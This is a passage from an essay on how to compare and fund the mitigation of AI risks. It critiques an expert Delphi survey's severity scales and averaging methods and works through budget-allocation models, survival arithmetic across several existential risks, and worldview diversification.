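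The mismatch matters because experts had to rate each risk by the most severe kind of harm it could cause. This rule appears in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online display of the results. Financial loss alone could therefore make an outcome catastrophic, and some experts read the scale this way. One treated $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, as the catastrophic level and wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceeded it. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as a catastrophe, even though it could happen in a flourishing society.

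Each rating covers all ten kinds of harm at once, so the ratings don't show how many experts reasoned like this. The finding about 18 risks may partly reflect experts' view that several existing problems are very expensive, and people who put present harms first would welcome that confirmation. It doesn't mean that experts see 18 likely ways for a million people to die.

The top level is also too broad for people who put extinction first. It includes both the death of a million people and the death of everyone, although the second is 8,000 times larger even counting only people alive today. An expert who gave 20 points to catastrophe might have been thinking mostly of costly cyberattacks or mostly of human extinction. The study can't show whether extinction should come before other harms because it never separates extinction from them.

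The scale had no column for harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, which many found difficult. One expert thought the risk almost certainly amounted to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. A single rating on a five-level scale for human harms can't express that view. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores to mean that the risk is unimportant. The scale also left out harm to animals.

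### Who supplies the probabilities

Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so a different group judged each one. The groups ranged from 34 people, who claimed expertise in environmental harm, to 163. Specialists may have chosen their subject because it worried them. If those in one field are gloomier than those in another, their risk will rank higher even if it is no more dangerous. People who chose to take part may also be more worried than experts in general. Only a fifth of the 826 people the team invited by email or through colleagues completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form.

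The format may also have raised the probabilities. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among several boxes tend to make the shares too equal. An expert with no idea what would happen might give 20 points to each of the five levels, including catastrophe. The highest average in the study was 21.5. If the researchers had split "catastrophic" into two levels, the experts might have given the two together more points than they gave the single level.

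Experts also had to decide which harms to attribute to AI. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" a given risk, but the world would have cyberattacks, inequality and carbon emissions without AI. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause, not just AI. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI may have become associated with these risks only because people are building it into everything.

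Forecasters gave much lower figures in an earlier tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar co-wrote a summary of its results on AI. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.35 per cent among AI experts and 0.01 per cent among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics.

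These figures don't contradict the Delphi results. The tournament's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi threshold, and no financial loss could meet it. The forecasts are also old, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the AI experts' figure was 35 times the superforecasters' on the same question, which is a reason for caution about the Delphi results too. Saeri and colleagues note that their own panel consisted of specialists, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but for an estimate of 10 per cent, that range runs from 1 to 100 per cent.

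The tournament also shows that changing the threshold for disaster can reverse the ranking of two risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13 per cent). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by then (0.38 per cent against 0.074 per cent).

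### Averages that hide the disagreement

Saeri and colleagues took the mean of the experts' probabilities, while the tournament's organisers used medians. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and one puts it at 91 per cent. The mean is 10 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. Either is valid, but the mean gives much more weight to the one alarmed expert. The difference matters here because the Delphi experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

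Averaging severity levels creates another problem, because it treats the step from negligible to minor harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. A risk that has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise does nothing scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A second risk that is certain to cause minor harm, meaning some injuries but no deaths, scores 2.0. The second risk ranks higher, even though the first kills 200,000 people on average if a catastrophe means a million deaths.

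This affects the study's top five. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigation lowered the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent, which implies about 17 per cent under business as usual. The figure for false information is well below that, at 12.8 per cent, yet false information is in the top five by severity score and misalignment isn't. A reader who cares most about catastrophe would swap the two. Readers can switch between the two measures on MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the results.

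A ranking also depends on whether it measures the danger now, the danger left after mitigation, or the difference between them. The experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, to 7 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for environmental harm after mitigation. Environmental harm would therefore be the choice for someone looking for the largest remaining danger, but someone looking for a danger that people can reduce might choose competitive dynamics. The experts were not assessing any particular policy, though, so each could imagine different measures, and risks that started high had more room to fall.

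Adding the probabilities also doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. If the risks all described the same few events under different names, the chance might be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

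### Borrowing from corporate risk management

Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose a simpler method in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. They point out that companies deal with very different risks all the time. A chemical manufacturer may face a spill this year and the end of its business model in a few decades, and a competent board plans for both. Companies often compare such risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact. In a tentative example for AI, Sætra and Danaher place human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at very high likelihood and lower impact.

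A board can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. The method's main advantage is that someone must write the decision down. A government that chose to tolerate the risk of extinction for now would have to say so, and its critics could then dispute the likelihood, the impact or the decision to do nothing. Sætra and Danaher also want the response to be proportionate to the risk, so recognising a remote danger needn't take much away from urgent work.

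In a risk matrix, though, "low likelihood" could mean one chance in twenty or one in a million, and the case for spending money to prevent extinction depends heavily on which it is. A society also has no single body that answers for all the losses, as a company's board does. In the Delphi study, experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. A developer can tolerate a risk because other people will bear it. Sætra and Danaher similarly call transferring risk a good option for corporations but not for society.

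They also recognise that some critics would refuse to take part. On one view, choosing which risks to measure is already political because it gives some people's fears an official standing. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further, linking longtermism to an ideology with roots in eugenics, and are unlikely to work with longtermists on a matrix. The Delphi study supports part of the objection, since its results were shaped by decisions about categories and thresholds, which involve values. But anyone who says that bias deserves more attention than extinction has compared the two, even if they refuse to measure them, and a written method at least shows other people how the comparison was made.

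### Words instead of numbers

The World Internet Conference report sorts AI risks into five classes without using probabilities: misuse and crime; threats to the integrity of information; failures in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids; slow effects on society and people's thinking; and catastrophic and existential risks. For each class, it describes the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the harm. For example, it rates the current harm from slow social effects as limited but predicts that these effects will accumulate. It cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students. Those who had practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers later scored about 17 per cent lower in exams than students who had never had one.

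Separating evidence from severity is useful because people often confuse how strong the evidence for a harm is with how large the harm would be. But the report's wording gives little help when two classes of harm compete for priority. An official who reads that misuse causes "substantial actual harm" and that the "potential consequences" of losing control are severe still doesn't know which should come first. The classes also overlap, as the report acknowledges. Four depend on what the harm affects and the fifth on its size, so an AI-assisted attack that killed millions would belong to both misuse and catastrophe.

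The kind of evidence used also biases the comparison. The report uses a count of AI incidents and hazards in the news, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025 and passed that number in the first eight months of 2026. Such a count can show that fraud is spreading, although it also depends on what journalists choose to cover. It is of very little help in assessing an event that would happen only once. Ranking risks by recorded incidents will therefore always favour present harms over extinction, which would always come first if risks were ranked by their worst imaginable outcome.

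### Ranking without a common unit

*AI Harmonics* (2025) argues that precise severity scores are often arbitrary, and proposes a measure that uses only the order of the levels. People can agree that severe harm is worse than substantial harm without agreeing how much worse. Order alone is enough to rank some risks. If one risk is at least as likely as another to reach every level of harm, and more likely to reach some of them, it is worse whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. But ranking the earlier pair, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a certainty of minor harm, requires someone to judge how much worse a catastrophe is.

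Multi-criteria scoring gives each kind of harm its own column. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Risk | Deaths | Violation of rights | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Software that wrongly accuses people of fraud | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| A chatbot's careless advice | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The chatbot scores no higher than either of the other risks in any column, so it comes last however the columns are weighted. The ranking of the other two depends on the weights. With equal weights, the biological attack averages 5.3 and the fraud software 4.0. If violation of rights counts for 60 per cent and the other columns for 20 per cent each, the attack gets 4.0 and the software 5.6. A table like this lets people see that they agree about the facts and disagree about the weights, which they can't see if analysts publish only the final score.

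Whether a weight is reasonable depends on the scale it is applied to. A 20 per cent weight for deaths may be reasonable if a score of 10 means a thousand deaths, but if 10 means human extinction, the same weight would make extinction count for less than a serious violation of rights.

### When harms have no common measure

Some people would reject any set of weights because they think certain harms are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them. Suppose an official can prevent either one death or 1,000 false accusations of fraud, and judges neither outcome worse than the other. If the two were exactly equal, one more accusation would make preventing the accusations the better choice. Most people in the official's position would still be undecided, which suggests that the two were never equal. But a common unit may still exist, and the official may just be unsure of the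 right exchange rate. Either way, the official can't get a reliable answer by adding up the harms.

Harms that can't be measured on one scale can still be compared in extreme cases. Almost anyone would accept one false accusation, quickly corrected, to prevent a million deaths. They can make that choice without having to say how many false accusations would outweigh a single death.

Adding unlike harms together loses information about who suffers and how. A total can't show whether a loss of $1 billion fell on a few insurers or on a million poor families. Adding harms together lets many small ones outweigh a grave wrong to one person. AlgorithmWatch holds that no benefit to others can justify violating basic rights, which rules out this kind of trade-off. A total also doesn't reflect whether harms are permanent unless someone includes permanence in the calculation.

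Refusing to add different harms into one total also has drawbacks. If only the worst kind of harm counts, as in the Delphi study, a risk that does severe damage in all ten categories ranks no higher than one that does severe damage in only one. Decision-makers without a total must still choose, and may follow habit or respond to lobbying, which is harder to criticise than a published weight. Their choices may also be inconsistent. Suppose one agency spends $50 million to prevent a single death from AI, while another rejects measures that would prevent deaths at $1 million each. Moving the money would save 50 people instead of one.

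Finding that mistake requires adding up only deaths, not putting a monetary value on privacy or democracy. Governments can therefore add up harms measured in the same unit and report the others alongside the total. They can also treat some rights as limits instead of including them in the total. For example, a legislature could ban discriminatory hiring software regardless of how the ban scored, and use the cost per life saved to choose among measures against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

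## Dividing effort among several risks at once

A funder who has ranked several risks still has to decide how much to spend on each. The same ranking can justify giving everything to the top risk or spreading the budget over all of them, depending on what extra money achieves.

### What extra money achieves

Suppose an official compares three unlike harms and weights them by how much good each million dollars spent on prevention would do: 6 for AI-assisted biological attacks, 3 for wrongful accusations of fraud and 1 for careless chatbot advice. If returns are constant, so that the hundredth million does as much good as the first, the whole budget should go to preventing attacks, because a million spent there always does more good than a million spent elsewhere. This would still be true if the weights were 6, 5.9 and 5.8.

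In practice, returns usually diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that in a field with many different problems, the benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. Suppose a field has about as many problems that cost $1 million to solve as problems that cost $10 million or $100 million. If the expensive ones are no more valuable on average, solving all the $10 million problems costs ten times as much as solving all the $1 million ones and does about as much good. Each doubling of resources then adds roughly the same benefit. New drug approvals in the United States seem to fit this pattern, since their number has grown steadily while research spending has grown exponentially.

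If the weights now measure the good done by each doubling, the official wants to maximise

6 × log(spending on attacks) + 3 × log(spending on accusations) + 1 × log(spending on chatbot advice)

An extra dollar spent on a risk does an amount of good proportional to the risk's weight divided by what people already spend on it. At the best split, this ratio is the same for all three risks, because otherwise the official could do more good by moving a dollar from one risk to another. The best split is therefore proportional to the weights, with 60 per cent of the budget for attacks, 30 per cent for accusations and 10 per cent for chatbot advice. A small change in a weight now changes the split only slightly.

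The logarithmic rule is least reliable early and late in a field's development. Cotton-Barratt cites research finding that progress in young fields more closely followed the square root of the number of contributors. With square-root returns, the best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, or about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. Work on controlling very capable AI may still be young enough for this to apply. Two officials who agree on every weight could therefore want quite different budgets if they disagree about which rule to use.

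### Why a donor and a government can act differently

The value of an extra dollar also depends on what everyone else is spending. Suppose the world already spends $70 million on preventing attacks, $20 million on preventing wrongful accusations and $10 million on chatbot advice. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to a risk's weight divided by the spending on it. These ratios are 0.086, 0.15 and 0.1, so a donor with $100,000 should give it all to preventing wrongful accusations, even though attacks have twice the weight. The same is true for any donor with up to $10 million, which would raise spending on accusations to $30 million and lower its ratio to 0.1, the same as for chatbot advice.

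Unlike the donor, a government with $100 million to add can change the proportions. It would bring the total to $200 million and aim for $120 million on attacks, $60 million on accusations and $20 million on chatbot advice. To get there, it should add $50 million, $40 million and $10 million, in that order. Half of the government's money therefore goes to attacks and none of the donor's does, although both use the same weights.

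The essay *When causes multiply* similarly concludes that a group with little influence over total spending should usually pick a single cause. So people can give only to extinction risk, or only to present harms, without thinking that society should do the same. But they need to know what others are giving, because a thousand donors who all respond to the same funding gap may overfill it.

### Surviving more than one fatal risk

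The calculation changes when any one of several risks could kill everyone, because people have to survive all of them. Suppose that an engineered pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, an uncontrollable AI system has a 50 per cent chance, and the two are independent. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that a pandemic does. The chance of surviving both is 45 per cent. Halving the pandemic risk raises it to 47.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. If the AI risk were only 10 per cent, the same work on pandemics would raise survival from 81 to 85.5 per cent, a gain of 4.5 points. Preventing a pandemic does less good when AI is more likely to kill the people saved. The two efforts are complements, so someone who works on pandemics has a reason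 to want other people to make AI safer.

Even so, a funder needn't divide the money evenly. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example in which the chance of surviving one catastrophe is 4 per cent and the chance of surviving another is 40 per cent. Raising the 4 per cent to 9 is better than doubling the 40 per cent to 80, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 per cent instead of 3.2.

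They also derive the best way to split a budget when each dollar adds a fixed amount to the chance of surviving a risk. For each risk, the funder divides the chance of survival by the amount the whole budget could add to it. The funder spends on the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio matches the next lowest, then spends on both. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 50 and 60 per cent, and spending the whole budget of $100 million on either would add 40 points. The best plan is to spend $62.5 million on the more dangerous risk and $37.5 million on the other, which raises both chances to 75 per cent and makes overall survival 56.25 per cent. Overall survival would be 56 per cent with an even split and 54 per cent if all the money went to the more dangerous risk.

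Most people don't choose this way. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 participants to divide an imaginary budget among several existential risks. In the first experiment, participants spread $100 million across three risks more evenly than they should have. They responded fairly well to how much the money would reduce each risk, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Descriptions that emphasised the chance of survival didn't remove the problem. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers whole spending plans, each with its effect on the total risk, instead of asking them to compare measures one at a time.

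For AI, the correction is probably small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the correction makes only a modest difference when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90 per cent. A slight improvement in a 90 per cent chance of survival is worth only 10 per cent more than the same improvement in a 99 per cent chance. Anyone who accepts Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI can therefore compare measures by the percentage points of risk they remove per dollar, with little error. The correction matters much more to people who think AI will probably kill everyone.

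High risk may also discourage people from trying to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how the danger of extinction affects people's patience. People can partly or fully offset the risk of their own death by having children, but they can't offset extinction. A greater threat of extinction therefore makes them care less about the future and gives them less incentive to invest in preventing it. David Thorstad's models led him to a related view, that people who want to reduce existential risk should stop trying to persuade others that it is already high, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023).

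That advice doesn't follow from the survival arithmetic alone, where only the risks that a measure leaves in place reduce its value. If AI were the only danger, halving a 50 per cent risk would add 25 percentage points to the chance of survival, and halving a 10 per cent risk would add five.

All these figures also assume that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that a reckless race between developers would cause both disasters, and that the pandemic would happen only in futures where AI killed everyone anyway. With the original risks of 10 per cent for the pandemic and 50 per cent for AI, the chance of survival would be 50 per cent, and halving the pandemic risk alone would add nothing. If the two disasters could never happen in the same future, the chance of survival would be 40 per cent, and halving the pandemic risk would add 5 percentage points. When the risks overlap as in the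 first case, separate remedies are less valuable and the case for stopping the race is stronger.

### When averting everything costs too much

A government may have to choose even among measures that each pass a cost-benefit test. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that funding all of them can be a mistake when they are expensive compared with the whole economy. Once a society has paid to avert one catastrophe, it has less to live on, so the next payment is a greater sacrifice.

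Their rule starts from two figures for each catastrophe. The benefit, w, is the largest share of its consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to avert the catastrophe. The cost, τ, is the share it would actually have to give up. They then convert both into utility, a measure of welfare, using a number η for how much more a lost dollar hurts as people get poorer. For η above 1,

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

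K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

In this form, the benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of (1 + K) for every catastrophe in the set)

Doing nothing scores 1. Suppose there are four identical catastrophes and η is 2. Society would give up 25 per cent of its consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 20 per cent, so every project passes a cost-benefit test. In utility terms, B is 1/3 and K is 1/4.

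| Catastrophes averted | Most that society would give up | Actual cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| One | 25% | 20% | 1.067 |
| Two | 40% | 36% | 1.067 |
| Three | 50% | 48.8% | 1.024 |
| Four | 57.1% | 59.0% | 0.956 |

Averting one or two of the four risks is best. Averting all four is worse than doing nothing, because it costs 59 per cent of consumption and society would give up only 57 per cent to do it. The total cost is less than 80 per cent because each successive project takes 20 per cent of the consumption left after paying for the earlier ones.

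Working down a ranking can also produce the wrong set, so an analyst has to compare combinations. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the worst catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting either of two smaller ones is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. A society that could avert only one should choose the worst, which scores 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting just the two smaller ones scores 1.41.

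Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They stress that their numbers are rough. Averting each would cost between 1 and 4 per cent of consumption, and each would be worth averting on its own. When η is 2, society should avert all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. When η is 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The higher η favours averting climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but very severe, because it gives more weight to severe losses.

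The result depends on how the model treats costs. The ordinary test works when η is 1, and it would also work if both catastrophes and their prevention changed the economy's growth rate instead of its level. The test is also a good approximation when the total cost is small. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost little more than 0.1 per cent of American GDP a year, so Martin and Pindyck's result gives little reason to reject it. The result matters much more in Jones's main scenario, where the best level of spending on AI safety alone is 15.8 per cent of GDP. A country that spent that much on one risk would have to reconsider what it could afford to spend on pandemics and climate change.

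Their model also covers only disasters that leave survivors, and the threat of one such disaster makes preventing another more valuable. In a simple case where a future catastrophe would halve consumption, society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption to avert it. If a second catastrophe of the same size is also coming, the figure rises to 40 per cent, because people who expect to be poorer value each remaining dollar more. A lasting depression caused by AI could therefore strengthen the case for preventing pandemics, while a risk of extinction from AI would weaken it.

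### Remedies that reduce several risks

Funders pay for projects, and one project may reduce several risks. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) models this problem for the state of Iowa, with 16 hazards, including tornadoes, cyberattacks and human disease, and 52 possible projects. Each project can make one or more hazards less likely, less damaging or both. The model puts a dollar value on six kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost crops, and searches for the set of projects that leaves the lowest expected loss within a given budget.

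The model includes diminishing returns because each project removes a share of the risk that the others leave. Iowa has about a 45 per cent chance of a severe flood each year. A project that halved this would remove 23 percentage points, but a second project of the same kind would remove only 11. Policymakers could in principle use the same method to choose among AI policies, but Akbari and MacKenzie had more than forty years of storm records for Iowa, and nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by AI.

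A simpler calculation shows when a shared remedy is better than a specialised one. Suppose independent testing of AI models would cut both the risk of a biological attack and the risk of a large wrongful-accusation scandal by 2 percentage points. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would cost the same and cut the risk of an attack by 3 points, but do nothing about the scandal. If a is the value of removing one point of the attack risk and s is the value of removing one point of the scandal risk, testing is better when

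2a + 2s > 3a, or s > a/2

Testing is therefore the better choice if a point off the scandal risk is worth more than half as much as a point off the attack risk. For someone who gives the scandal less weight than that, screening is better, even though testing removes more points in total.

Two groups can both lose by following this logic separately. Suppose one group cares only about attacks and the other only about scandals, and each can afford one measure. Each can buy either a specialised measure that cuts its own risk by 3 points or testing, which cuts both risks by 2. If both buy their specialised measures, each risk falls by 3 points. If both pay for testing, and the second payment achieves as much as the first, each risk falls by 4. But either group would do better still by buying its specialised measure while the other paid for testing. Its own risk would then fall by 5 points and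 the other group's by only 2. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The groups need a binding agreement, or a government that pays for testing out of taxes.

Their gain depends on the second payment being useful. If it cut each risk by only one more point, joint testing would remove 3 points from each, no more than the specialised measures would. This could easily happen once the most obvious tests had funding.

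Policies that avert more than one catastrophe can also reverse the conclusion from the example of four identical catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck's method treats two catastrophes that a single policy averts as one catastrophe, with one cost. If two policies each averted two of the four, and each cost as much as averting one, the score for averting all four would rise from 0.956 to 1.49, making it the best choice.

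### Splitting money between worldviews

So far the weights have been fixed, but a funder may be unsure whose weights to use. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) describes how Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, dealt with this. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour preventing global catastrophes, and another, charities with good evidence that they help the world's poorest people. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

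Karnofsky begins with the case against dividing effort among several risks. A donor who wants to do as much good as possible on average has no obvious reason to hedge. Investors diversify because going bankrupt is especially bad for them, but a donor who backs the wrong cause merely does no good.

His answer relies on diminishing returns. Suppose one worldview is five times as good as each of nine others, and giving any of them ten times as much money only doubles the good it does. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best worldview, the whole budget does 10. Splitting the budget evenly among all ten does 5 units under the best worldview and 1 under each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

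He also considers people whose values would differ no matter how much they learned. Before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would also support the others' causes. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person would give up as much as half of the good they could do by their own standards, but the others would gain far more.

Neither argument applies to everyone. Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversification to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to someone who is sure that one cause is far better than the rest. If the best worldview in the example were 10,000 times as good as the others, concentrating on it would do 20,000 units of good, while spreading the money would do about 10,000. People who count 10¹⁶ future lives therefore have a reason to reject diversification. But Karnofsky is unsure whether anyone should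 trust such calculations, and a funder can't settle that doubt with the same calculation.

Open Philanthropy developed the idea in 2018 by planning separate budgets, each with its own standards. It expected at least half of its money to go to worldviews focused on the long-term future, and about 10 per cent to straightforward charity. One reason for separate budgets was that averaging between moral views can give opposite answers depending on the unit. Suppose a donor thinks a chicken is equally likely to matter 1 per cent as much as a person or not at all. If the donor measures value in people, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a person on average, so helping huge numbers of chickens looks very worthwhile. If the donor measures value in chickens, a person is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomically large number of them, so the average is astronomical and helping people always looks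 better.

A "moral parliament" is a more flexible version. The funder imagines delegates for each worldview, usually in proportion to how plausible it seems, and asks what they would agree to. Delegates who care most about present harms might let others have most of this year's research money in return for strict rules on hiring software. Open Philanthropy also wanted to shift money between its worldviews, as if by agreement, so that a worldview would get more when it had an exceptional opportunity.

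Without such deals, fixed budgets waste money, as Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on present harms and $10 million on extinction risk. This year, an extra $1 million could prevent 100 wrongful accusations or pay for one good safety project. Next year, it could prevent only 40 accusations but pay for two projects. If the foundation moves $1 million from extinction risk to present harms this year and moves $1 million back next year, it prevents 60 more accusations and funds one more project. Both sides gain, so nobody has to decide how many accusations a safety project is worth.

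Sempere doubts that bargaining is the best solution, because the outcome would depend on how stubborn or skilful each side was. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of different causes and adjust their grants accordingly. But he concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. A foundation may know it is missing good trades without being able to tell which ones.

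The funder must also decide what counts as a separate worldview. Three delegates for discrimination, fraud and lost work would have more influence than one delegate for present harms, just as a risk's place in a ranking can depend on how broadly its category is defined. Giving each worldview votes according to its plausibility would prevent this only if the funder divided a worldview's votes among the parts whenever it split one.

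Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, thinks that backing a single cause requires too much confidence in judgements about morality, the effects of actions and attitudes to risk. It made this argument while announcing a fund that supports several causes, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But a pooled fund gives small donors a way to diversify, because it can be large enough for diminishing returns to matter.

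Governments have less need of a moral parliament, since voters with different values already elect representatives. But future generations and people in other countries can't vote in those elections, although a national decision about AI could harm them. A foundation can include delegates for both groups in its moral parliament.
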